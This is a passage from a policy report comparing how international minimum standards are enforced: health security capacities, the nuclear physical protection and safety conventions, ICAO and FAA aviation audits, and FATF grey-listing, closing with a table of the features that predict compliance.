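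Real outbreaks are too rare in some countries to provide enough evidence, so inspectors would also need unannounced drills. They could send a test sample from a rural clinic and time the result, or check whether the officials on duty can open an isolation ward without waiting for a minister. They should not accept paperwork as a substitute, because Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found no link between deaths and the indicator that combined reporting under the Regulations with disaster planning.

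Each essential ability also needs its own minimum, because in an epidemic excellent laboratories do not make up for a government that cannot coordinate its regions. Averaging lets strong laboratories offset that weakness in the overall score, as happened with the American score.

Trust is harder to require by treaty, because no government can order its citizens to trust it. A treaty can require practices that help earn trust, such as publishing outbreak figures promptly and training local people whom residents already know. Patel and Sridhar describe how Liberia's reforms to community health care after Ebola helped when Covid-19 arrived, and how teams in Sierra Leone adapted their Ebola quarantine methods. An inspector could check whether such teams exist and have enough staff, but this would be indirect evidence of whether people will listen to them.

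The standard should also require countries to register deaths reliably. The disputes over Covid-19 figures show that many countries do not, and without reliable records neither a government nor its neighbours can tell whether meeting the other requirements saved lives.

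## Nuclear security and nuclear safety conventions

Nuclear theft is closer to a pure weakest-link problem than an epidemic is, because thieves who want material for a bomb can look for the worst-guarded site, while an outbreak begins wherever a virus reaches people. The thieves would need about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *About the NTI Nuclear Security Index and Radioactive Source Security Assessment* counts 22 countries that hold at least one kilogram of such material.

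Reactor accidents fit the model less well. A badly run reactor can contaminate neighbouring countries, but it does not make distant reactors less safe, and a country without reactors cannot cause such an accident. Separate treaties cover nuclear security, which means protection against theft and sabotage, and nuclear safety, which means preventing accidents and limiting their effects. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supports both treaties. Its inspectors check whether states are diverting civil nuclear material into weapons, but they do not check the guards and fences that protect it.

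### Firm rules for shipments, few for storerooms

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, set a binding minimum standard for civil material in international transport. According to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a party "shall not export" nuclear material without assurances that it will be protected in transit at the levels set out in an annex. The most sensitive category includes any shipment of 2 kilograms or more of plutonium. Escorts must watch such a shipment constantly and stay in close contact with response forces. If it is stored on the way, only people who have passed a trustworthiness check may enter the store.

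Parties must also obtain these assurances before they import material from a country outside the treaty, so a government that refused to join could still have to meet the transport standard to trade with them. This is an access condition, like those that airlines and banks face.

Governments accepted far fewer obligations at home. They had to make nuclear theft a crime, prosecute or extradite suspects and help one another recover stolen material. But the treaty did not affect their "sovereign rights" over domestic use, storage and transport. The transport rules applied only once a consignment had left the sender's facility, so a government could escort plutonium to the border exactly as the annex required while leaving the facility it came from almost unguarded.

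### What the 2005 Amendment requires

In July 2005 the parties adopted an Amendment that extends the treaty to civil nuclear facilities, to material in domestic use and storage, and to sabotage. The main duties are in a new Article 2A, whose wording becomes less strict as it gets more specific.

| Part of Article 2A | What a state must do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | Run a system of protection against theft and sabotage | "shall establish, implement and maintain an appropriate physical protection regime" |
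| Paragraph 2 | Have laws, a competent authority and other necessary measures | "shall" |
| Paragraph 3 | Apply twelve Fundamental Principles | "shall", but only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable" |
| The principles themselves | For example, inspect sites, keep the regulator independent and rehearse emergency plans | Mostly "should" |

A state that had neither passed a law nor set up an authority would plainly be in breach. A state that has done both but never inspects its sites can defend itself on two grounds. The principle on inspection uses only "should", and the state need apply it only where practicable. A state may also exempt material that it "reasonably decides" does not need this protection.

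The Stimson Center, an American research institute, criticized the qualifier in paragraph 3 as vague. It acknowledged that the qualifier gives states flexibility but warned that it leaves many issues open to later interpretation and that what is practicable may change within five or ten years.

The phrase can have legal force. Since 1949, English courts have interpreted similar words in workplace safety law to require an employer to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Amendment's version is weak mainly because hardly anyone can apply it. One party may take another to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state can opt out of that procedure when it joins, and few governments would sue before a theft had occurred.

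The Amendment provided for one review conference, five years after it took effect. Further conferences take place only if a majority of parties ask for them. The first met in 2022 and the second is due in April 2027.

### Eleven years to enter into force

The Amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties to the original Convention, including those that joined after 2005. Every three states that joined the Convention without ratifying the Amendment therefore raised the number of ratifications needed by two. The Convention had a little over 110 parties when they adopted the Amendment, so about 75 ratifications would have been enough then. By 2016 it had 152 parties, and the number needed had risen to 102.

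The Amendment faced little organized opposition. Many governments had no nuclear material and saw no need to hurry, while others had to change their criminal law first. The US Senate approved the Amendment in 2008, but Congress did not pass the legislation needed for ratification until 2015. Nicaragua supplied the 102nd ratification in April 2016, and the Amendment took effect on 8 May. "It has taken us nearly 11 years to get here," said Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, in World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016).

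According to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* (2025), the Convention has 165 parties, of which 138 have joined the Amendment. The other 27 are bound only by the original 1980 duties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *What the data shows* (2026), which presents its latest Nuclear Security Index, counts 47 countries outside the Amendment among the 175 it studies. Of those 47, eighteen are in sub-Saharan Africa and fourteen are in Asia and the Pacific. Most have no nuclear material worth stealing, but smugglers could still move material through them.

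The absence of Iran, North Korea and Egypt matters more. Iran and North Korea hold weapons-usable material, and Egypt is building its first nuclear power station. None of the three is on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's list of parties, and only Liberia and Mongolia have joined since that list was compiled. Of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities, 46 are parties. Taiwan, the fourth non-party, cannot join a treaty of this kind because few governments recognize it as a state.

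So few countries remain outside the Amendment, and they are so unusual, that comparing them with the parties cannot usefully show whether joining makes a country's sites more secure. A narrower test is whether parties meet their duty to inform the IAEA of the laws they have passed to carry out the Convention. Only 12 had done so by December 2015, according to SIPRI (2016), the Stockholm peace research institute. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025) puts the total at 84 by the end of 2024, which is still only about half the parties, even though reporting takes little effort. Parties with nuclear material or facilities have done better. Of these 46, only Bangladesh, India, Morocco, South Africa and Uzbekistan have not reported.

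### How a recommendation becomes a condition of sale

The detailed standard is in INFCIRC/225, an IAEA document that is not binding by itself. The Amendment's preamble recognizes only that such recommendations "can provide guidance". The IAEA has published recommendations on physical protection since 1972. The current version recommends, for instance, that states define a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat. Sites with the most sensitive material should also test their defences every year through exercises such as mock attacks.

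The current version of INFCIRC/225 is 15 years old, although a recommendation ought to be easier to update than a treaty because no parliament has to ratify it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative judges that this version covers cyberattacks and insider threats poorly. A committee of member states approved a revision in December 2024, and the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) records that experts held two meetings on the new text the following spring.

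Countries that sell nuclear technology can make the International Atomic Energy Agency's recommendations on physical protection (INFCIRC/225) binding on their customers. Under the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 member governments, buyers must protect what they receive at agreed levels. The guidelines are voluntary, but members apply them through their export licensing laws. American rules go further and require the buyer's protection to be at least comparable to INFCIRC/225.

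The United States also needs a bilateral agreement with a country before it can export reactors or fuel there, and by law that agreement must include a guarantee of adequate physical security. *Negotiating Nuclear Security* (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026) explains that Congress decided long ago that the chance of profit was not reason enough to sell nuclear technology. A buyer that fails to meet the guarantee risks losing fuel and spare parts for a power station that cost it billions of dollars, and that risk is a stronger incentive than anything in the Amendment.

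Someone still has to check that buyers meet the conditions of sale. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 55 visits that American teams had made since 1994 to foreign sites holding US nuclear material. The sites had met the IAEA's guidelines on only about half of the visits. The office also found that the agreements gave American officials no specific right to enter the sites and inspect security, so they needed permission to check whether buyers were keeping their promises.

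Competition between suppliers limits the method further. Russia is building power stations in Egypt, which is outside the Amendment, and in Bangladesh. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, neither country requires nuclear sites to screen staff before hiring them or has basic rules to protect the sites from cyberattack. Any security conditions Russia may have set for these sales have not closed those gaps. Suppliers also cannot impose conditions on material that a country makes for itself, as North Korea does.

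### The summits and the advisory missions

Between 2010 and 2016 the United States tried a different approach, asking heads of government to make promises in front of one another. The four Nuclear Security Summits brought together some fifty countries that held more than 98 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material. Holgate, who led the American preparations, explains in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that experts already knew how to improve security, but leaders had not been willing to take hard and expensive decisions. The organizers relied partly on President Obama's popularity to attract other leaders and extract commitments from them.

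Leaders at the summits made 935 national commitments, none of them legally binding. Groups of like-minded countries also signed joint statements on subjects such as insider threats, without waiting for the rest to agree. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase 2026) credits the summits with major progress, including the removal of all civilian weapons-usable material from fifteen countries. Ratifications of the Amendment quadrupled after 2009.

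Neakrase works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns on this subject, so both accounts come from people with a stake in the summits' success. Some of the removals also grew out of older American programmes that would have continued anyway. But the record since the summits ended in 2016 supports their view that the meetings themselves made a difference. Only two more countries have given up their material. A group of senior officials that was supposed to carry on the work became dormant during the pandemic, and in 2024 an IAEA ministerial conference on nuclear security failed for the first time to agree on a declaration. The summits seem to have worked mainly as deadlines, because a leader who had to speak in front of fifty others needed something to announce.

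Holgate also describes a political obstacle that better drafting would not remove. Many developing countries see nuclear security as a favour they do for the West, or believe that nuclear disarmament would solve the problem. This gap between North and South may have narrowed slightly during the summits, but has widened again.

A government can ask the IAEA for an International Physical Protection Advisory Service mission, in which foreign specialists review its laws and visit its sites. The IAEA has carried out 108 of these missions in 63 countries since 1996, six of them in 2024. It shares the good practices that the teams find, but keeps the details of each country's weaknesses confidential. Publishing those details would help thieves, and confidentiality probably makes governments more willing to invite a team. However, neighbouring countries cannot tell whether a government has acted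 on the advice.

Most of the IAEA's nuclear security work depends on voluntary contributions. The fund that supports this work had a budget of €28 million in 2024. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026), the European Union warned of a significant shortfall in parts of the programme.

### The 2026 Nuclear Security Index

Since neither the IAEA nor the parties publish an assessment of each country, the main public comparison comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Its researchers and a partner from the Economist Group score countries out of 100 on their stocks and sites, security measures, support for global norms, national laws and capacity, and risk environment, which includes corruption and armed conflict. They publish separate rankings for the 22 countries with weapons-usable material, countries with little or no such material, and 48 countries and areas with facilities that someone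 could sabotage. When the researchers change the method, they recalculate older scores so that readers can compare editions.

The Index relies on public information, so it mostly measures what regulations require. It cannot show how well guards do their jobs, and a secretive country may score worse than it deserves. The overall score can also hide serious gaps, as the Global Health Security Index's did, so the individual findings are more useful.

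| Regulations require | Countries and areas |
|---|---|
| Some screening of staff before hiring | 43 of 50 |
| At least basic protection from cyberattack | 39 of 48 |
| Staff to report suspicious activity | 26 of 50 |
| Background checks, drug tests and psychological assessment | 20 of 50 |
| Regular assessments of security culture | 14 of 50 |
| Realistic tests against likely threats, and regular mock attacks | 12 of 50 |

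Most governments have written the basic rules, but few require tests of whether those rules work. India and Israel, both parties to the Amendment, have no regulation requiring nuclear facilities to keep inventory records. Operators may keep them anyway, but a site without good records might not notice a theft. None of the Amendment's twelve principles mentions inventories. A state arguably needs such records to meet its firmer duty to locate missing material quickly, but no official body exists to make that argument.

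Australia leads the first ranking with 92 points, and North Korea is last with 25. Since the 2023 edition, Russia has fallen seven points to 47, and the United States has fallen ten points to 66, the largest drop the Index has recorded. The United States now ranks 14th of 22. The Nuclear Threat Initiative attributes the US decline partly to three executive orders in 2025 that, in its view, undermined the political independence of the American nuclear regulator. One of the Amendment's principles is that states should take steps to keep the regulator effectively independent of bodies that promote nuclear energy. The word "should" and the qualifier would make it hard for another government to show that the United States had broken the treaty, even if that government accepted all of the Index's findings.

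The same organization also reviews the security of radioactive sources, such as those in hospital equipment, which someone could use in a "dirty bomb" that scatters radioactive material. A voluntary IAEA code covers these sources. Of the 176 countries and areas in the review, 148 have made a political commitment to the code, but 54 have no security requirements for radioactive sources. At least 26 have therefore made the commitment but have no such requirements.

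### Material outside the Convention

The Convention does not apply to military material, which made up 85 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material in 2016, according to SIPRI. SIPRI attributed the Amendment's narrow scope to strong opposition from some nuclear-armed states. The preamble only records an understanding that military material receives, and will continue to receive, "stringent physical protection".

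Military nuclear material has not always been well protected. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where the United States stores highly enriched uranium for weapons, and reached the wall of the storage building. Resolution 1540 covers military stocks but does not specify how well states must protect them.

The Amendment also leaves the conduct of armed forces in war to other branches of law. Russian troops have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station since 2022. Between March 2025 and May 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative recorded battles or explosions within ten miles of nuclear facilities in 16 countries.

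### Switzerland's proposal after Fukushima

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 after the Chernobyl disaster, covers civil nuclear power stations on land. Its parties must have a regulator, license their reactors and make "all reasonably practicable improvements" to older ones. If operators cannot bring a reactor up to standard, the government should plan to close it, but may consider the country's energy needs and economy in deciding when.

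The Convention relies on peer review. About every three years, each government writes a report on its own safety measures, answers written questions from the others and defends the report at a meeting in Vienna. The Convention contains no penalties. Its drafters hoped that governments would improve their reactors to avoid embarrassment and because safe reactors were in their own interest.

Japan was a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011 and knocked out most of its emergency power. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. Peer review under the convention had not led Japan to correct the plant's poor flood defences.

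Switzerland later proposed an amendment to the article on reactor design. It would have required parties to ensure that new reactors were designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminated the surrounding land for years. Parties would also have had to apply those objectives when deciding on improvements to existing reactors. In April 2014 enough parties voted to send the proposal to a special diplomatic conference.

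The second part drew the most objections. A molten-core catcher or a stronger containment building is fairly easy to include in a new design, but fitting one to a reactor from the 1970s may be very expensive or impossible. The United States, which had about a hundred reactors, most of them decades old, led the opposition. American officials argued that regulators were already ordering improvements after Fukushima, and that an amendment would take years to enter into force and leave parties with different duties.

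The diplomatic conference met on 9 February 2015, reached no consensus on the Swiss amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The declaration is not legally binding, but it sets much the same objective for new reactors as the amendment. It also calls for regular safety assessments of existing reactors and timely improvements where "reasonably practicable or achievable".

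The objection about delay was serious. The physical protection Amendment was by then almost ten years old and still not in force, even though it needed ratification by only two-thirds of the parties. An amendment to the safety convention needs three-quarters, and then binds only the states that have ratified it. If the countries with the oldest reactors had stayed out, the new rule would have applied mainly to governments that already followed it. By contrast, all the parties at the conference supported the declaration and agreed to report on it from the next review meeting onwards.

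Switzerland also had a good argument. Reactors can run for sixty years or more, and a later government under pressure to keep electricity cheap can drop a political promise much more easily than a treaty duty. The existing duty to make practicable improvements had not protected Fukushima, and it gave other governments no common objective for judging whether an improvement was worth making.

Even so, the Swiss text would have been a weak minimum standard. It named an outcome to avoid but set no measurable limit. It would have strengthened the commitment legally, but the same peer review would have applied, still without penalties, and no one would have gained new authority to judge compliance.

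### Peer review since 2015

Governments began to report on the declaration at the 2017 review meeting. The pandemic forced them to postpone the 2020 meeting, which they combined with the next one in March 2023, so six years passed between reviews. Each country's review produces a list of challenges, and the country must report its progress at the next review. Most national reports are now public because the parties agreed to publish them unless the country objects. The IAEA still encourages more states to join. For years, Iran was the only country outside the convention that operated a nuclear power station.

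Reactors in many countries are safer than they were in 2011. Operators have bought mobile pumps and generators, raised flood barriers and installed filters to trap radioactive material if they have to release pressure. But national regulators ordered many of these changes in the first two or three years after Fukushima, before the declaration existed. Peer review may have spread good ideas and kept some governments from delaying work, but it is hard to separate its effect from what regulators would have done anyway.

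The European Union provides a partial test of the Swiss approach. In July 2014 it adopted a binding directive with a similar objective. New reactors must meet the objective in full, and for older ones it guides improvements that are "reasonably practicable". Members must also take part in a joint review of a chosen safety topic at least every six years, and the European Commission can take a government to court if it fails to carry out the directive. France, which has the EU's largest reactor fleet, accepted these terms, so a binding objective can work for a country with many old reactors. But EU members already had a shared court and a long habit of obeying it, and the parties to the worldwide convention have neither.

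Under both the directive and the declaration, the national regulator is the first to make the hardest decision, which is whether a particular improvement to an old reactor is practicable. The worldwide review produces no public reactor-by-reactor list of the improvements that regulators rejected because of cost. Without one, other governments cannot easily tell whether a regulator judged carefully or gave in to the operator.

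## Aviation and anti-money-laundering standards

Aviation and banking both make access conditional on meeting standards, as nuclear suppliers do with their customers, but they apply these conditions to far more countries. A government can usually keep its reactors running even if its nuclear regulator does poor work, but if its aviation regulator does poor work, its airlines may be unable to add flights to the United States. If it does little about money laundering, foreign banks may stop handling its payments.

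### A right to differ, at a price

The Chicago Convention (1944) governs international civil aviation. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that has 193 member states and adopts standards on subjects such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and accident investigation. Under Article 37, states promise only to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity".

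Article 38 of the Chicago Convention lets states opt out of a standard. A state that finds it "impracticable to comply", or thinks it needs a different rule, must notify ICAO immediately. A state that does not intend to follow an amendment to a standard has sixty days to give notice. ICAO's Council informs all the other members, but nobody has to approve the difference.

These two articles alone would make the standards close to permissive. Article 33 gives the standards force by requiring states to recognize one another's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if the rules they were issued under are "equal to or above the minimum standards". Under Articles 39 and 40, a certificate or licence must list any way the aircraft or pilot falls short, and that aircraft or pilot then needs each country's permission to enter. A government can therefore keep a lower standard for domestic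 flights without breaching the treaty, but the aircraft and pilots it certifies to that standard lose automatic entry to other countries.

This works only if states report their differences. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that just over 60 per cent of audited states had an effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO of them. The rest may not know where their rules fall short, and other countries may go on accepting their certificates. Article 33 also does not appoint anyone to decide whether a state's certificates meet the minimum, so each state first decides this for itself when dealing with another's certificates.

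### From voluntary visits to compulsory audits

For half a century ICAO had no means of checking whether states supervised their airlines properly. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* recounts how some members complained about this in 1995. ICAO began with voluntary assessments, carried out 67 in two years and found problems around the world. In 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities recommended compulsory audits, which began on 1 January 1999. ICAO's regular budget was to fund the audits, and every state had to sign the same memorandum of understanding without changes. Health ministries have so far resisted making the Joint External Evaluation compulsory.

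ICAO also disclosed more over time. At first, only the assessed government saw the results of a voluntary visit. From 1999, all members received a summary of each audit. Later, members received the whole report and the public received a summary. In 2010, the ICAO Assembly told the Council to find a way to publish the most serious unresolved safety concerns.

Auditors work through a standard list of questions, and the edition they used from 2022 to 2024 had 790. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily, so a country that builds no aircraft is not marked down on questions about aircraft design. Across 159 states, the average score rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024, and ICAO puts it at 69 per cent for 2025. Scores differ widely between the parts of the system.

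| Score (%) | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | West and Central Africa, 2014 | West and Central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | 67.9 | 82.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | 34.5 | 61.0 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | 34.5 | 48.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | 28.5 | 35.7 |

West and Central Africa now scores above the world average on aviation law, but less than half as well on fixing safety problems. A parliament can pass a model law in one session, but enforcement needs inspectors every year. About 45 per cent of states cannot ensure that they recruit and keep enough qualified staff, partly because the industry pays more.

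Repeat audits show that a country's standards can slip. Since 2014, ICAO has recorded 50 cases in which a country's score rose between audits, by an average of 21 points, and 39 in which it fell, by an average of 15. Governments grading themselves would probably not have reported such large falls.

The audits are compulsory but not always prompt. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audits and other activities in 2025, and seven postponements. That year the programme identified 2,862 shortcomings and closed 985. By the end of 2024 ICAO had never audited six members, including Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen. The programme's new head wants to consider time limits on scores because some are so old.

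Flying has become much safer since the audits began. In 2025 there were four fatal accidents on about 38 million scheduled flights. The number of fatal accidents is far lower than ICAO would expect if the best accident rate of 1975–1999 had continued as traffic grew. But aircraft, cockpit warning systems and pilot training improved over the same years. ICAO gives technology part of the credit, and its comparison cannot separate the effect of technology from that of the audits.

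### How Mexico lost and regained its rating

Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also made its own assessments of whether other countries supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the agency rates countries, not individual airlines, so a well-run airline suffers if its national regulator is weak.

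A country that meets the standards is in Category 1, and one that does not is in Category 2. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country that already fly to the United States may continue at their current level, with closer inspection, but may not expand or change their services. Airlines that do not yet fly there may not start. Both groups can avoid these limits by hiring aircraft and crews from a properly supervised airline elsewhere.

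The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 on 25 May 2021, after an assessment that began in October 2020. Mexican airlines kept their existing American routes but could not add any, while their American competitors could. American airlines also had to stop selling seats on Mexican flights under their own flight numbers (code-sharing), which hurt Aeroméxico and its partner Delta. Mexico amended its aviation law in 2023, and FAA specialists helped its regulator correct the faults. The country returned to Category 1 on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after losing the rating (AviTrader, 2023).

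The FAA had also downgraded Mexico in July 2010 and restored its rating that December. The threat to Mexican airlines' business evidently prompted the government to act both times, but the first fixes did not last. Other governments have been slower to respond, or less able to. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists Bangladesh and six Eastern Caribbean states that share a regulator in Category 2 as of April 2025.

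### A list that banks enforce

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, applies similar pressure without a treaty. Under its 40 Recommendations, governments should criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and make it possible to find out who really owns a company. States do not ratify the Recommendations, which are not legally binding by themselves, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, most through regional bodies modelled on FATF.

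Governments check one another through mutual evaluation. Experts from other countries compare a state's laws with each Recommendation, then visit to judge how well the system works in eleven areas, such as whether prosecutors win convictions for money laundering. FATF or the regional body publishes the report. A country with poor enough results usually has a year to improve. If it does not, FATF can put it on a public "grey list" and agree an action plan with its government. A team must visit to confirm the reforms before FATF removes the country from the list. A shorter "black list" covers the most serious cases, including Iran and North Korea.

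Grey-listing carries no formal sanction, but banks react to it because their own regulators can punish them for handling criminal money. HSBC, for example, agreed in 2012 to pay American authorities $1.9 billion. A bank may question customers from a listed country more closely, charge them more or close their accounts. Each bank makes its own decision about risk, so no international body has to vote for a penalty. The European Union keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which largely follows FATF's, and the law requires European banks to make extra checks on business with them.

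### What listing does to money and laws

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), International Monetary Fund economists Kida and Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, using machine learning to choose which other characteristics to adjust for. Grey-listing was associated with an average fall in capital inflows of 7.6 per cent of GDP, spread across direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank lending.

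This is a large number, since many developing countries receive less than that in an ordinary year. Collin, Cook and Soramäki found a smaller effect in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), which used records from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages. Listed countries received up to 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before, and the study found little sign of an effect on trade. Both figures can be right, because one study measures value against GDP and the other counts payments. But FATF tends to list countries with weak institutions, which also deter investors, and no statistical adjustment can fully separate that effect from the effect of listing. Listing probably does reduce inflows, but the size of the reduction remains quite uncertain.

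There is stronger evidence that listing changes laws. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than others. FATF judged in its own 2022 review that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its Recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012.

### Laws for show, powerful states and poor ones

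Many of these laws do little in practice. According to the same FATF review, 52 per cent of countries had the laws needed to identify the real owners of companies, but only 9 per cent were effective at doing so. The aviation audits found a similar gap, and the likely cause is the same. A government under threat of listing will first do what evaluators can verify most quickly.

Even so, the reforms had some effect. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for help setting up an untraceable company. Firms in tax havens, which had faced years of pressure from blacklists, asked for proof of identity more often than firms in rich countries, and American firms were among the laxest.

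FATF's record also supports the complaint that powerful states escape its penalties. Its first blacklist, in 2000 and 2001, named 23 countries and territories, none of them members. In 2016 the United States received the lowest rating for its rules on company ownership, but its other results kept it off the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting under it. FATF does sometimes list members, such as Turkey from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. But a listing would put less pressure on the United States, because banks can drop customers in a small country much more easily than they can stop dealing in dollars.

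Aviation is somewhat more even-handed. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China, the European Union and many others grounded the aircraft while the FAA still considered it safe. The FAA grounded it too on 13 March. Foreign regulators could act against the FAA's judgment because each controlled its own airspace. But they were acting against one aircraft type, and nobody has threatened to downgrade the United States as a whole.

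Poor countries bear the heaviest costs. They must pay for inspectors, financial investigators and new registers, and they may lose investment in the meantime. In 2025 the grey list included Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen, whose governments could hardly carry out an elaborate action plan. FATF had changed its criteria in 2024 so that it would not normally review the least developed countries unless they posed a significant risk, and it would give those it did review two years to improve instead of one. This leniency makes sense for money laundering, because very little of the world's dirty money passes through such countries, but it would be dangerous for a true weakest-link problem, where the exempted states might be the ones that matter most.

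Lack of money does not always prevent reform. Nigeria's aviation score rose from 70 to 91 per cent after an ICAO mission, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), and FATF took the country off the grey list in October 2025. But Nigeria has large airlines and banks that gain from foreign access, which gives its government a reason to reform and some means of paying for it.

### What depends on a market

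In both regimes, the penalty works only if the state wants something that others control. In 2013 the FAA stopped rating countries whose airlines had not flown to the United States or shared codes with American carriers for four years and whose regulators had little contact with the agency (FAA). If no airline from a country does either, its government loses nothing by neglecting the standard. North Korea is already cut off from most of the world's banks, so it has little to fear from another year on the black list.

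The market must also be hard to replace. Nearly every large bank needs access to dollars, so a listed country cannot simply take its business to banks that ignore the list. Nuclear suppliers have less control because they compete for buyers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes denying advanced chips to states without certified AI regulation, which would raise the question of whether those states could get the chips elsewhere.

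How well exclusion from a market protects others also depends on the risk. A country that bars unsafe aircraft removes much of the danger they pose to it, even if the government responsible for them never reforms. Closing money launderers' bank accounts offers less protection because they can switch to cash or a shell company elsewhere. A travel ban can at best delay the arrival of a virus.

Compulsory audits, a common list of questions, published results and return visits do not depend on a market. The World Health Assembly could adopt all of them for the core capacities if its members agreed. A government that failed such an audit would be embarrassed and might be offered help, but it would lose trade only if other states chose to impose that penalty.

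## Why some standards were met and others were not

The records of the existing treaties and standards give some idea of how much a penalty would add to an audit.

| Rule | Verb and qualifier | Level and date | Who judges | Help for poor states | Cost of failure | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), Article IV | "shall"; "necessary" | Neither | Nobody | Voluntary | None | Nobody measures it |
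| BWC yearly declarations | Political commitment | Set forms; 15 April | Nobody | Training | None | About 60% of parties filed in 2024 |
| Resolution 1540 | "shall"; "appropriate effective" | List of forbidden acts; no date for laws | A committee records laws but makes no findings of breach | Voluntary | None so far | Over 180 states have reported; more have laws than in 2004 |
| Health regulations, core capacities | "shall"; no qualifier | Annex 1; 2012, extended to 2016 | The state itself, or outside experts if invited | "to the extent possible" | None | 64 of 193 states said in 2014 that they met it |
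| Nuclear security Amendment | "shall", then mostly "should"; "reasonable and practicable" | Twelve principles; no date | Nobody | Advice on request | None | 12 of 50 countries and areas require realistic tests and mock attacks |
| Nuclear supplier rules | Condition of sale | Agreed level of protection, before export | The supplier, if the buyer admits its inspectors | Left to the supplier | Loss of fuel and parts | Sites met the guidelines on about half of 55 American visits |
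| Aviation standards | Comply or report a difference | Detailed standards; 60 days to report a difference from a new one | ICAO's auditors and the FAA | Expert missions | Limits on flights to the United States | Average audit score of 69% in 2025 |
| Money-laundering Recommendations | Not legally binding | 40 Recommendations; usually a year to improve | Experts from other countries | Extra time for the poorest | Grey list, to which banks react | 76% of countries had satisfactory rules in 2022; 9% were effective at finding companies' real owners |

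The figures in the last column cannot be compared directly, because health ministries graded themselves while outside auditors graded aviation regulators. The figures therefore do not show that states follow aviation rules twice as well as health rules.

### Legal force, means and penalties

Legal force does not explain well which standards states met. Two-thirds of states did not report meeting the binding health standard by 2014, while most countries changed their laws in response to the non-binding money-laundering rules. The comparison is rather unfair to the health regulations, because passing a statute costs much less than building a laboratory network.

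Comparing duties within one instrument is fairer, because their legal force is the same. Under the health regulations, nearly every state returns the yearly form, but replies to WHO's outbreak queries are often late or missing, and only a third of states claimed to have the core capacities in 2014. All three duties are binding. Among the BWC's Middle Eastern parties, nearly all named a contact point but very few reported on their compliance, and neither request was binding. Under both treaties, states met the easy standards more often than the expensive or awkward ones.

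Binding law can still be useful in other ways. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes how Uruguay relied on the WHO's tobacco treaty to defend its tobacco controls before a tribunal. The money-laundering rules also depend indirectly on binding law, because banks fear punishment by their own national regulators.

Lack of means explains much of the health record, since many of the governments that asked for extensions were dealing with wars or had too few staff. But the United States had the means to register its most dangerous laboratories long before 2001. Mexico regained its aviation rating within five months in 2010, so it had probably lacked the will more than the means.

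Penalties fit more of the cases in the table, but they require someone to decide whether a state has broken the rules. The Security Council could punish a state that ignores Resolution 1540, but its committee never finds that a state has done so. A nuclear supplier can cut off a customer's fuel, but American inspectors needed the customer's permission to inspect.

Even where judges are strong, penalties have limits. The threat of losing routes can lead a parliament to pass an aviation law quickly, but it does not supply trained inspectors. West and Central Africa still scores far better on aviation law than on fixing safety problems.

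There are too few cases to show which feature matters most. The aviation and money laundering regimes have detailed rules, outside judges, penalties and industries that want foreign business, and the health regulations lack most of these. Any of them could explain the difference in compliance. Four yes-or-no features (legal force, an outside judge, funded help and a penalty) can combine in sixteen ways, and the table has only eight rows. Governments also choose where to accept penalties, perhaps mainly where their own companies gain from common rules.

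### Do states comply because treaties ask for little?

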